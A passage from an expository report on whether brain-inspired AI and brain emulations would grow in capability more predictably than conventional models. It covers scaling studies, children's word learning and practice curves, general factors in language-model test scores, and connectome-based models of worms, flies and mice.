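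The comparison measures performance, though, and doesn't forecast a larger model's performance from smaller ones. It also matches the designs by parameter count rather than compute. A Dragon Hatchling reuses the same weights in every layer, whereas a standard transformer has separate weights in each, so the Dragon Hatchling may use more compute per token at equal size.

*BDH vs Linear-Attention Baselines*, a small independent replication, reports these losses from one of its two graphics cards:

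| Parameters | Dragon Hatchling | GPT-style transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 2.60 | 3.24 |
| 50 million | 2.61 | 3.25 |
| 100 million | 2.74 | 3.28 |

The Dragon Hatchling has a much lower loss at every size, but neither design improves as it grows. A likely reason is that the larger models had too little training to benefit from their size. On the second card, the Dragon Hatchling's losses were 0.08 to 0.19 nats higher, which is about as large as any difference between the sizes. The replication also gets the original paper's name wrong. It offers some support for the Dragon Hatchling's low loss but can't be used to judge how the design scales.

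The main follow-up in 2026 was BDH-CQ, a smaller model with 150 million parameters. Pathway (2026) reports that it scored 29.2% on ARC-AGI-1 at a cost of $0.0007 per puzzle, and names Łukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the transformer, among those who reproduced the result. This is good evidence of low cost, but one model at one size can't extend the scaling curve beyond 1 billion parameters.

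### Models converted from conventional ones

The largest brain-inspired language models do not clearly provide the range that these studies lack, because their developers did not train them from scratch. *SpikingBrain* (2025) presents two models that use spike-like signals, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. The developers converted existing language models to a new architecture and then continued the training on less than 2% of the usual amount of data. The resulting models match many open transformers.

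This makes the models useless for comparing how the two kinds of AI grow in capability. Most of a converted model's abilities come from the conventional model it was converted from, so its performance mainly reflects the scaling of the conventional design. Counting only the compute used for conversion is also misleading. If a developer uses 100 units of compute to train a conventional model and 2 more to convert it, a chart that plots the result against 2 units makes the spiking design appear to need about one-fiftieth of the compute it took.

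The two SpikingBrain models differ in design as well as size. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), which describes their successor, explains that only the larger one divides its work among specialized subnetworks. Conversion is a sensible way to get a faster model, which was the developers' main aim. To learn what the spikes contributed, they would have to give the same extra training to an unconverted copy of the parent model.

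### Removing the brain-inspired part

The same approach works for any of these designs. Remove the brain-inspired part, retrain the system, and see whether the scaling curve changes.

1. Choose one part and a plain replacement for it. For HRM's hierarchy, the replacement is a looped transformer, which keeps the repetition.
2. Train both versions from scratch on the same data. Match their compute as well as their parameters, which ARC Prize did not do.
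3. Repeat this at four or more sizes, because an effect at one size may not last. In a search for model improvements described in *GitSwarm* (2026), 15 of 17 ideas that had helped a small model also helped at full size. In a later phase only 1 of 8 did, and several made the full-size model worse.
4. Tune both versions at every size, or use settings known to carry over. *Chimera* (2026), a scaling study of image and video models, treats this as a condition for a meaningful curve. Run several random seeds too, since a change of seed alone moved the loss by 0.010 in GitSwarm, as much as some of its improvements did.
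5. Fit a curve to the smaller models of each version, forecast the largest one, and compare the errors as shares of the naive error.

If the two curves have the same shape and one is lower, the brain-inspired part improves performance without making growth more predictable. If their slopes differ, the part changes how much a system gains from more compute, but either version could still be easier to forecast. Only a consistently smaller forecast error for the version with the brain-inspired part would support the claim that the part makes growth more predictable.

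The comparison of dense and spiking RWKV models comes closest to this procedure, but at 10²⁰ operations the researchers trained only the spiking version. A dense RWKV model trained with the same number of operations would show whether removing the spikes makes the forecast better or worse.

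## Checking whether brain-like systems develop abilities as people do

Some forecasts don't need a scaling curve. An adult who hears a child speak in full sentences can guess a good deal about what else the child can do, because the adult knows other children. The case for brain-inspired AI relies on this kind of knowledge. In steps, the argument is:

1. People's abilities correlate, so someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others.
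2. Abilities develop in a known order, so a child's present skills indicate which ones will come next.
3. A system modelled on the brain would have the same correlations and the same order.
4. A few observed skills would therefore reveal most of the system's other skills, including the next ones to appear.

Even if all of this holds, a forecaster who knows the order in which skills appear can predict how soon the next one will arrive only if human abilities also grow in a regular way.

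### How smoothly people learn

Children say their first words at 8 to 14 months, and know about 300 words by age two and about 60,000 by age 18. Many psychologists believed that word learning switches from slow to fast at around 50 words, which they called the vocabulary spurt. Some took it as evidence of a change in the child's mind, such as realizing that everything has a name. A forecast based only on the slow stage would badly underestimate the fast one.

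Most children don't seem to go through such a switch. In *Reexamining the Vocabulary Spurt*, Ganger and Brent (2004) fitted each child's rate of word learning with an S-shaped curve, which has a distinct transition from slow to fast, and with a curve that rises gradually. The S-shaped curve fitted better for only 5 of 38 children. In *Modelling vocabulary growth from birth to young adulthood*, Moore and ten Bosch (2009) found that a single growth function described data from almost 1,800 children quite well, and they saw little evidence for a separate spurt.

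Word learning does speed up, though, and it can do so without any change in how the child learns. *Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion* (McMurray, 2007) showed that learning accelerates whenever a child learns many words in parallel and there are fewer easy words than moderately hard ones. In the paper's simulation, each of 10,000 words gained one point per time step, and the child learned a word when its points reached that word's threshold. The thresholds followed a bell curve. The simulated child learned 1,481 words in the first 2,600 steps and another 3,966 in the next 600, so the rate rose more than elevenfold. Learning still accelerated when each new word made the remaining ones harder to learn.

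A smaller version shows how this happens. Suppose there are 100 words, each word gains one point a month, and the thresholds range from 1 to 9 points. One word needs 1 point, four need 2, ten need 3, and so on up to thirty that need 5. The number of words then falls with each higher threshold.

| Month | Words learned that month | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 | 35 |
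| 5 | 30 | 65 |
| 6 | 20 | 85 |
| 7 | 10 | 95 |
| 8 | 4 | 99 |
| 9 | 1 | 100 |

At the end of month 3, a forecaster who assumes that the child will keep learning 10 words a month would predict a total of 35 by month 5. One who assumes that the total will keep tripling, as it did in month 3, would predict 135, which is more words than the example contains. The correct total is 65. A forecaster who knew the thresholds could get every month right, but nobody has a list of thresholds for a new AI system's abilities. McMurray expected the same acceleration in any system that learns many things in parallel, so it wouldn't distinguish a brain-like system from a transformer.

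Real children may speed up even more than this. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analyzed vocabulary checklists that parents had filled in for 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow with age *t* as

$$\text{odds} \propto t^{\kappa}$$

The value of κ is 1 if experience always counts equally, and higher if later experience counts for more. The estimates for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. A child with a 50% chance of saying "ball" at 18 months would have a 53% chance at 20 months if κ were 1, and a 75% chance if κ were 10.6.

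Frank then trained small GPT-2 transformers on up to 24 million words from recorded conversations with children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The models' exponents clustered around 1. Each doubling of the text removed about 20% of the loss that more text could still remove, and a scaling law with a minimum loss fitted the results almost perfectly. The children's proportional return on new experience, by contrast, kept rising. The children also varied far more than the models, and most children's records were too sparse to predict how strongly a particular child's learning would accelerate. Allowing for acceleration still improved forecasts for 92% of the children who had at least five earlier checklists.

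On this evidence, a conventional network's word learning is easier to extrapolate than a child's, but how much easier is uncertain. In McMurray's simulation, a word gains points steadily but goes from unknown to known in a single step, and a sharp threshold like that would also produce a high κ. Frank also measured the children's learning by the words they spoke, but the models' learning by the probability they assigned to each word.

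Adults practicing a skill seem to follow a simpler rule, but which rule depends on whether researchers look at groups or individuals. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom examined 15 experiments in which people got faster at a task with practice. After averaging across people, they found that a power law fitted better than an exponential curve in every case. In 2000 Andrew Heathcote and colleagues fitted each person's data separately in 17 data sets and found that most people followed an exponential curve, in which each round of practice removes the same fraction of the remaining room for improvement.

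Averaging creates the difference. Suppose two people both start 8 seconds slower than their eventual best time. In each session, one closes half of the remaining gap and the other closes a tenth. Their average gap shrinks by 30% in the first session, 24% in the second and only 12% in the sixth, although neither person's rate has changed. The fast learner soon has almost nothing left to gain, so the average increasingly reflects the slow learner's rate. A power law has this kind of falling rate.

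Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, reanalyzed the same experiments, along with a further one, and found that most tasks fitted a *delayed* exponential better. The share of the possible improvement that remains after *N* rounds of practice is

$$\frac{\tau+1}{\tau+e^{rN}}$$

where *r* is the learning rate and τ sets the delay. With no delay, τ is 0 and the curve is an ordinary exponential. If *r* is 0.5 and τ is 20, the learner still has 92% of the improvement to come after two rounds, 52% after six and 12% after ten. A forecaster who fitted an ordinary exponential after two rounds would expect 67% to remain after ten.

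Some of these delays end abruptly when a person finds a better method. In one experiment, people checked sums such as F + 9 = O, where 9 is the number of letters to count forward from F. Response times for some problems stayed long and then dropped quickly, probably because people began to remember the answer instead of counting. Individual learning curves matter for emulation because an emulation would copy one person, whose learning may not follow the average.

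### Whether scale or architecture makes a network more human

The argument also depends on brain-like design producing human-like abilities. Vision offers the best test, because neuroscientists have recorded how primates' brains respond to images and which images the animals confuse. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained more than 600 vision networks that varied in size, design and amount of training data, and compared them with these recordings.

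They measured two kinds of likeness. For neural alignment, they used a network's internal activity to predict how neurons in several visual areas would respond to new images. For behavioral alignment, they checked whether the network mixed up the same objects as primates did. A score of 1 is the highest possible on either measure. With compute *C* in units of 10¹³ operations, the fitted curves were

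$$S_{\text{behavioral}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}$$

These give the following scores:

| Training compute (operations) | Behavioral alignment | Neural alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²² | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.73 | 0.47 |

Behavioral alignment keeps rising slowly, while neural alignment is already close to its ceiling of 0.48. Reaching a behavioral score of 0.9 would take more than 10³⁰ operations, though Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

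Architecture mattered mostly at the start. Convolutional networks, whose design suits images, resembled the brain fairly well even before training. CORnet-S, which has feedback loops somewhat like the brain's, also did well with little data. Transformers started with lower scores and needed more data to improve. With enough data, the designs reached similar scores. Adding data helped more than adding parameters, and behavioral alignment closely followed accuracy at naming objects.

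So ordinary networks came to make more human-like mistakes by getting better at the task, while their resemblance to the brain increased little further. This is evidence against the idea that only a brain-like mechanism can produce a human-like pattern of errors. A mechanism closer to the brain's might still produce that pattern sooner or more fully, since the study didn't include the more biologically plausible designs.

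Research on language models has found a similar pattern for neural alignment. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026) used language models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict brain scans of nine people listening to stories. In the Qwen family, the 3-billion-parameter model predicted the scans as well as the 14-billion one, and both scored 0.07 higher than the 1.5-billion one. Compressing the models often made them worse at handling grammar and links between sentences, but most compression methods barely changed how well the models predicted the scans.

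Longer training also stops improving a model's match with the brain. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a study that followed models through 34 checkpoints over 300 billion tokens of training. The match peaked after only 2 to 8 billion tokens, then levelled off or fell. It tracked formal competence, meaning command of the rules of a language, and not functional competence, the ability to use language for things like reasoning. To forecast what a model can do, a forecaster mostly needs to know about functional competence.

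Some earlier studies reported that larger language models match the brain better. Part of that gain may come from the method, because a larger model represents each word with a longer list of numbers, which gives the researchers' regression more numbers to fit to the brain data even if the model has learned nothing useful. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment that corrected for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same size. After the correction, the benefit of scale shrank and in some cases reversed.

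There is better evidence that similarity to the brain is somehow connected to ability. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to stop matching brain recordings while still predicting text. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than control models, and training models to match the brain more closely often improved their results. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the alignment themselves. But the tasks tested only language, so the result is little evidence of whether a brain-aligned model would have the same balance of other abilities as a person.

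A learner built from realistic neurons would be a more direct test, but existing ones are too limited. The system in *Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain* (2025) learns word meanings and basic word order, such as whether the verb comes before or after the object. It has too few abilities to compare their pattern with a person's.

### Whether one ability reveals the others

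In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarize this with a *general factor*, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between people. It typically accounts for 40% to 60% of that variation.

Conventional language models also have a general factor. Ilić and Gignac reported it in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). Models with more parameters tended to score higher on it, with diminishing returns. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a general factor in a newer set of models. Krakauer tracked the factor over time in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), using models released since 2019.

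| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 5 | 77% |

The studies used different statistical methods, so small differences between the percentages mean little. Not every study finds a single factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found three factors, comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, though they correlated with one another.

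After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the average correlation between two tests of language models was 0.71. Squaring that figure shows that one score accounts for about half of the variation in another. For people, a general factor of 40% to 60% on five equally correlated tests would imply correlations of 0.25 to 0.50, so one score would account for only 6% to 25% of the variation in another, or somewhat more if the battery contained more tests. A single test therefore seems to be a better guide to how a language model ranks among other models than to how a person ranks among other people.

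The models' factor comes partly from how developers build them. Later models are better at almost everything, which is why Krakauer's figure fell when the time trend was removed. Developers also train on overlapping text and aim for good scores on the same well-known tests, many of which measure similar things. The correlation can still be useful for forecasting, but it could weaken once developers build different kinds of models.

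Krakauer's general factor may already have begun to weaken. On four tests, it explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. The last figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. Scores near the maximum on the easier tests could also lower the correlations, because they leave little variation to explain.

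Krakauer also reports trade-offs between skills. With the general factor removed, 7 of the 10 correlations between tests are negative, and the average is −0.24. However, the arithmetic alone would produce almost exactly that average. When all five tests carry nearly equal weight in the factor, removing it leaves each model's scores measured from that model's own average. A model above its average on some tests must be below it on others, and with five tests this forces the mean correlation to about −0.25. The differences between pairs of tests are more informative. With only the time trend removed, grade-school mathematics had a correlation of 0.90 with writing code but 0.47 with graduate-level science questions, so a model's mathematics score would predict its coding score much better than its science score.

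A strong general factor also doesn't imply that AI models have the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as people. Suppose three people and three AI models take a history exam and a test of counting objects in pictures.

| | History | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 20 | 90 |
| Person 2 | 40 | 95 |
| Person 3 | 60 | 100 |
| Model 1 | 20 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 40 | 10 |
| Model 3 | 60 | 15 |

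Within each group, history and counting scores correlate perfectly. Yet a person who scores 60 in history counts without error, while a model with the same history score gets most of the counting wrong. To predict one ability from another, a forecaster therefore needs data from systems of the same kind. For the next conventional model, that data can come from hundreds of earlier ones. The first brain-like system would have no predecessors, so the forecaster would have to use data from people, and the forecast would be good only if the system had a human profile of abilities. GPT-5, which lacks that profile, has mixed results on software tasks that take people about two hours, which shows how poorly a task's difficulty for people can predict whether such a system will succeed.

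### Whether models learn in the same order as children

If a network learned skills in the same order as children, forecasters could use child development to predict the order in which its abilities would appear, but not when. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) tested this with 48 GPT-2 models trained on Wikipedia articles. Every 100 training steps, they gave each model pairs of sentences and checked whether it assigned the grammatical one a higher probability. All the models ended up above chance on 64 of the 96 kinds of test. The researchers counted a skill as acquired when a model reached 90% of its final accuracy.

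The models learned the 64 skills in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.74 between pairs of models. They began learning hard skills before they had mastered easy ones. About 95% of the skills began improving within the first 300 steps, and the skills differed mainly in how quickly they improved. McMurray's model assumes this kind of parallel learning.

The researchers compared the models with earlier data on 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to 6 years. The children produced simple sentences first, then questions, then sentences with relative clauses, such as "The boy that I saw sang". In 46 of the 48 models, the matching skills appeared in the same order. If the order had been random in each model, about 8 would have matched.

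That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. All 48 models had the same design and training text and differed only in their random seeds, so they are effectively one kind of learner tested many times. Three skills can be ordered in only six ways, so one kind of learner would have a one in six chance of matching the children's order by luck. The tests also differed, because researchers recorded which structures the children used in speech but checked whether the models matched verbs to subjects. On relative clauses, the models seem to have simply matched the verb to the nearest noun, and they failed when that gave the wrong answer.

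The order could also come from the language itself. Simple sentences are more common than nested ones and take fewer steps to process, so learners of many kinds might master them first. Word learning gives a way to check this. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested whether the order in which models learn words helps predict when children learn them. The models' order added nothing useful to a forecast based on how common a word is, how concrete its meaning is and its word class.

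Its second test used vocabulary reports for 20 children and models trained on each child's own language environment. The models were slightly better than chance at identifying which words the child could say. Word frequency alone did a little better, and the models' advantage over chance disappeared once the researchers controlled for it. Counting how often people say a word is therefore at least as useful as training a network for predicting when a child will say it.

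Different training text can also change the order in which abilities develop. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) found that models trained on speech to children learned what verbs mean well before they became good at grammar. In models trained on written text, the two improved more closely together. If text alone can change the order within one type of network, there is no strong reason to expect a brain-inspired network trained on web pages to develop abilities in the same order as a child.

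### Which systems would start with a human profile

A faithful emulation of an adult would start with that person's profile of abilities. A forecaster wouldn't need the general factor, because the person could take a wide range of tests before the scan, and those results would predict the emulation's scores far better than population averages could. If nobody modified the emulation, a forecaster could also predict its later learning, but only as roughly as individual practice curves allow. A distorted emulation would need new tests, since a copying error might damage one ability and spare another.

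An infant emulation would be harder to forecast. Frank suggests that children's word learning accelerates partly because their memory and processing speed improve over the first three years, and partly because they use the language they already know to learn more. A scan captures a brain at only one moment, so the emulation's builders would also have to reproduce how an infant's brain matures, and give the emulation something like a childhood, with a body and people who talk to it. If they got any of this wrong, norms for children's development could mislead them about the order and timing of its abilities.

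There is much less reason to expect a human-like profile of abilities from a network that borrows only a few principles from the brain. The spiking language models that Saunders and colleagues trained had no body and learned only from text, whereas a toddler learns to walk, grasp objects and get an adult's attention long before reading anything. Despite its spikes, such a network might explain photosynthesis before it could judge whether a cup will fit on a shelf. Steven Byrnes's brain-like AGI would share more with people because it would use the brain's learning algorithms, but it too could develop unfamiliar strengths if its experiences and goals differed from theirs.

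Researchers could test the claim by training a brain-inspired network and a conventional one on the same data, then comparing how closely each network's successes match the order of difficulty for people. If the brain-inspired network matched no better, people's experience with human minds would be no more useful for forecasting its abilities than for forecasting the conventional network's.

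## Judging progress toward a working brain emulation

A faithful emulation would start with the abilities of the brain it copies, but nobody has made one of any animal yet. The evidence so far comes from partial models of worms, flies and mice. Most of them predict what a nervous system does over a few seconds, which is useful for judging fidelity but little help in forecasting how an emulation's abilities would grow.

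### The map and the rules

Building an emulation requires scanning a brain to record which neurons connect to which and how strongly, and finding the rules by which neurons respond to their inputs and change over time. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, so at roughly 100 bits per synapse, a map of its connections would fill about 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes).

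Nobody can predict what a circuit will do from a map without the rules. Suppose a neuron receives 40 synapses from an excitatory neighbor and 30 from an inhibitory one, and both neighbors fire. If all the synapses are equally strong, excitation exceeds inhibition by 10 and the neuron may fire. If each inhibitory synapse is 1.5 times as strong as an excitatory one, inhibition exceeds excitation by 5 and the neuron stays silent. The map is the same in both cases. Good rules are no more useful without a map, because nobody would know whether the neuron had those inputs. A particular person's memories and skills also presumably lie mostly in the connections.

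Better microscopes only partly solve this. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but can't distinguish receptor proteins that look alike. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) write in their review *Connectomes* that "synapse counts do not translate directly into functional weights". A connectome, or wiring map, also omits the state of neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits respond, and it records a single moment in the animal's life.

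### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its connectome, or neural wiring map, nearly 40 years ago. No one has yet emulated the worm, which suggests that a wiring map is not enough.

The most complete attempt is BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma and colleagues published in December 2024. According to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, the model divides each neuron into several connected segments, so signals take time to travel along it. The simulated neurons drive 96 muscles in a soft body, which moves through a simulated fluid, and the neurons receive input from the changing concentration of food around the body. The virtual worm moves much as a real one does, and its movement changes when the researchers disturb its synapses.

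The researchers took the wiring from the connectome, but they had to adjust the connection weights and delays repeatedly until the simulated neurons had electrical properties like those measured in real worms. A match on those properties is therefore partly a result of the fitting. Realistic crawling is also a weak test, because many different settings could produce it. The model doesn't reproduce any individual worm, and its connections stay fixed while it runs.

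*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes another worm model, which simulates less. It calculates the activity of a core group of neurons and uses activity recorded from real worms for the others it covers. This is a sensible way to study a circuit, but an emulation would have to generate all of that activity itself.

A worm's brain is hard to emulate partly because its neurons also influence each other without synapses, by releasing chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue. Recordings show that the wiring alone poorly predicts how activity spreads from one neuron to the rest. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) argues that a whole-worm model would need several kinds of experiment on the same animal, repeated over many animals. Researchers can now map, stimulate and record the worm's entire nervous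 system, so the obstacle may be collecting and combining the data rather than inventing the tools.

### The fly

A fruit fly has about 400 times as many neurons as the worm and 7,000 times as many synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the connectome of an adult fly's central brain into a simulation of 127,400 neurons. These are leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, as in SpikeGPT, but their connections come from the map instead of from training. Each neuron follows two equations:

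$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g-(v-v_{\text{rest}})}{T} \qquad\qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g}{\tau}$$

Here *v* is the neuron's potential and *g* is its current input. The potential rests at −52 millivolts, and the neuron fires when it reaches −45. *T* is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5. When an upstream neuron fires, *g* rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two if the upstream neuron is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. The 0.275 was the model's only free parameter, and the researchers took the other constants from earlier work. They used software predictions of which neurons excite and which inhibit.

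Because *g* fades while the potential is still rising, a single jump in *g* raises the potential by at most about 16% of the jump's size. Raising a resting neuron's potential by the necessary 7 millivolts therefore takes about 160 excitatory synapses active at once. Doubling the free parameter would halve the number of synapses needed.

The main test concerned feeding. When a fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a tube-like mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 pulses a second, and MN9 fired in every simulation. After they shuffled the connection weights at random, it fired in only 1 simulation out of 100, so the model's success depends on the fly's actual wiring.

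They then compared the model with living flies. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and recorded whether the proboscis lifted.

| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted lifting | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no lifting | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Always predicting "no lifting" would have been right about 92, or 87%. The model therefore made 5 errors instead of 14, which is a real improvement but less striking than 95% accuracy sounds. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with experiment, or 84% excluding this screen.

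The most convincing results are those that a simpler reading of the evidence would have got wrong. Earlier work suggested that Ir94e taste neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not fully suppress it on strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both predictions. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly. The second group may have a weaker effect because it also excites neurons that inhibit the cell.

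The model's errors also tend to come from its simplifications. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so switching on an inhibitory neuron alone has no effect. In a real fly, that neuron could quiet a second inhibitory neuron and so release a third neuron from inhibition. The model also failed on a cell type called Usnea, which seems to signal with neuropeptides, small proteins that the model leaves out. The researchers don't expect its exact firing rates to be accurate.

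In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modeled the fly's visual system. They fixed the wiring among tens of thousands of neurons of 64 types and trained 734 unknown values until the network could detect motion. The model's predictions agreed with recordings from 26 earlier studies. It needed few trained values because the wiring was fixed and neurons of the same type shared values. But this method needs a task to train on, and for most of a brain nobody can state the task as clearly as motion detection.

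### A virtual fly with a body

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to groom and then eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) described the result as an upload with "91% behavior accuracy". The 91% matches the share of correct predictions in the 2024 study, which tested a brain model without a body. Most of those predictions were about which neurons take part in feeding or grooming, and their accuracy does not measure how closely a virtual fly's behavior matches a real fly's.

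Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious. It describes the fly as a combination of published parts: the 2024 brain model, the visual model and a simulated body with 87 joints. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, but only a few of them control the virtual body. The team chose by hand how strongly each of those few affects movements such as turning. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. The company calls the visual activity "decorative" because it hardly affects behavior.

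An experiment by Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington shows why realistic walking is weak evidence that a brain emulation works. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how the team connected a simulated worm brain to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The combination walked realistically, although worms have no legs. The artificial network had learned to walk, and the worm's wiring supplied little more than a varied signal.

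Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that a random network attached to Eon's virtual body might also produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and now works at Eon, agreed that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

The criticism applies more to how the virtual fly walks than to when it eats. The sugar signal reaches MN9 only through the brain model, and shuffling the weights in the 2024 study almost always broke that link. So the wiring probably contributes to the virtual fly's choice between walking and eating, but the 2024 study had already shown this. Eon could settle which behaviors depend on the wiring by running the same body with a shuffled connectome and reporting which ones survive.

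Newer maps should reduce hand-fitting. The connectome used in the 2024 model covers only the brain, but much of the circuitry that moves the legs and wings is in the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. A map of the fly's entire nervous system appeared in *Nature* in June 2026. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that the map shows many local circuits coordinating behavior, with less central control than researchers had assumed. If so, a model of the brain alone would leave out some of the circuits that determine the fly's behavior, as well as circuits that carry it out.

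Kyllmann and Keesey also list a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. With maps of both sexes, researchers can begin to separate wiring that all flies share from wiring that differs between sexes or individuals. This matters for emulation because a model that works equally well for any fly represents the species rather than the particular fly that was scanned. But the maps don't contain the rules for how neurons respond, and two maps are too few to measure how much individuals vary.

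### The mouse

Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, which has about 700 times as many neurons as a fly's. The MICrONS project has mapped part of the mouse visual cortex. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes MICrONS data that combine wiring, position and recorded activity for nearly 12,000 neurons, or about one in 8,000 of those in a mouse brain. Artificial networks that start from this wiring do better on decision-making tasks than networks without it. This suggests the wiring is useful, but it doesn't show that the networks reproduce what a particular mouse's neurons do.

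Most work on the mouse therefore starts from neural activity instead of wiring. Researchers record many neurons while an animal watches images or performs a task, then train a network to predict the recordings. Such a model can be accurate without having any part that corresponds to a real synapse, so it differs from an emulation, which would reproduce the mechanism that generates the activity.

Pooling data from several animals helps fill the gaps in these recordings. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* (2025) introduces NeuroPaint, a model trained on recordings that cover different but overlapping sets of brain areas in different animals. It infers activity in the unrecorded areas better than linear regression or an established method that models each recording's hidden dynamics. Because it relies on what brains have in common, it is better suited to a generic mouse brain than to an emulation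 of one mouse, which would also need whatever that mouse doesn't share with the others.

Several organizations are now betting that such models will keep improving as language models did. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others have released or started building large models of human or mouse brain activity this year, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. It is "far from settled" whether more data will bring that improvement. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether a model that predicts brain activity will explain it. A forecaster can do without an explanation while conditions stay close to those in the training data, but they won't stay close for an emulation that learns new things.

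### How fidelity depends on the data

If a model's fidelity rose smoothly with the amount of data, developers could forecast how much data a faithful emulation would need. Even with the amount of wiring data fixed, that total depends on how many neurons researchers also have to record, because networks with the same wiring can behave in many different ways.

*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) studied this using simulated networks in place of brains. A "student" network had the same wiring as a "teacher" network but lacked the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as how strongly each one responds to input. The researchers adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a sample of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the rest. Two of the teachers used real fly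 wiring, one from a larva's movement circuit and the other from an adult's circuit for sense of direction.

Recordings from a small sample of neurons were enough to predict the activity of the others well above chance, but the predictions failed without the wiring. The minimum sample size depended on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly, the number of independent patterns in it), not on the number of neurons. Suppose the activity of 1,000 neurons always consists of three patterns mixed in different proportions. Recordings from a few neurons reveal the patterns, and the wiring helps to determine the mixture in each unrecorded neuron. A network of 100,000 neurons with only three patterns would need about as many recordings.

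This is encouraging for large brains, since the number of recordings need not grow with the number of neurons. But the forecast then depends on how many dimensions the brain's activity has, which nobody knows for a human. A person who talks, remembers and plans probably produces activity with far more dimensions than a fly keeping track of its heading, and a sample large enough for one task may be too small for another. An emulation also has to do much better than "well above chance", and its builder might not have the right kind of neuron model from the start, whereas the student did.

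No one appears to have measured how a whole-brain model's accuracy rises as its map improves. The shuffling test on the fly model compares only the correct weights with random ones. Researchers could easily run a graded version by deleting 1%, 5% and then 20% of the synapses at random and counting how many of the 164 tested predictions fail each time. If accuracy fell gradually, they could estimate how good a scan has to be, but a sudden drop would show that a small loss in scan quality can make the copy much less accurate.

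Progress may be uneven. The fly model's known errors cluster around neuropeptides and background inhibition, so a more accurate synapse count would do little to correct them, while a survey of which neurons use which neuropeptides might correct many at once. Similarly, having a nearly complete wiring map of the worm for decades did not produce a faithful model. Fidelity may therefore level off as one kind of data accumulates and rise again when researchers add another, and a curve fitted before such a rise would not predict it.

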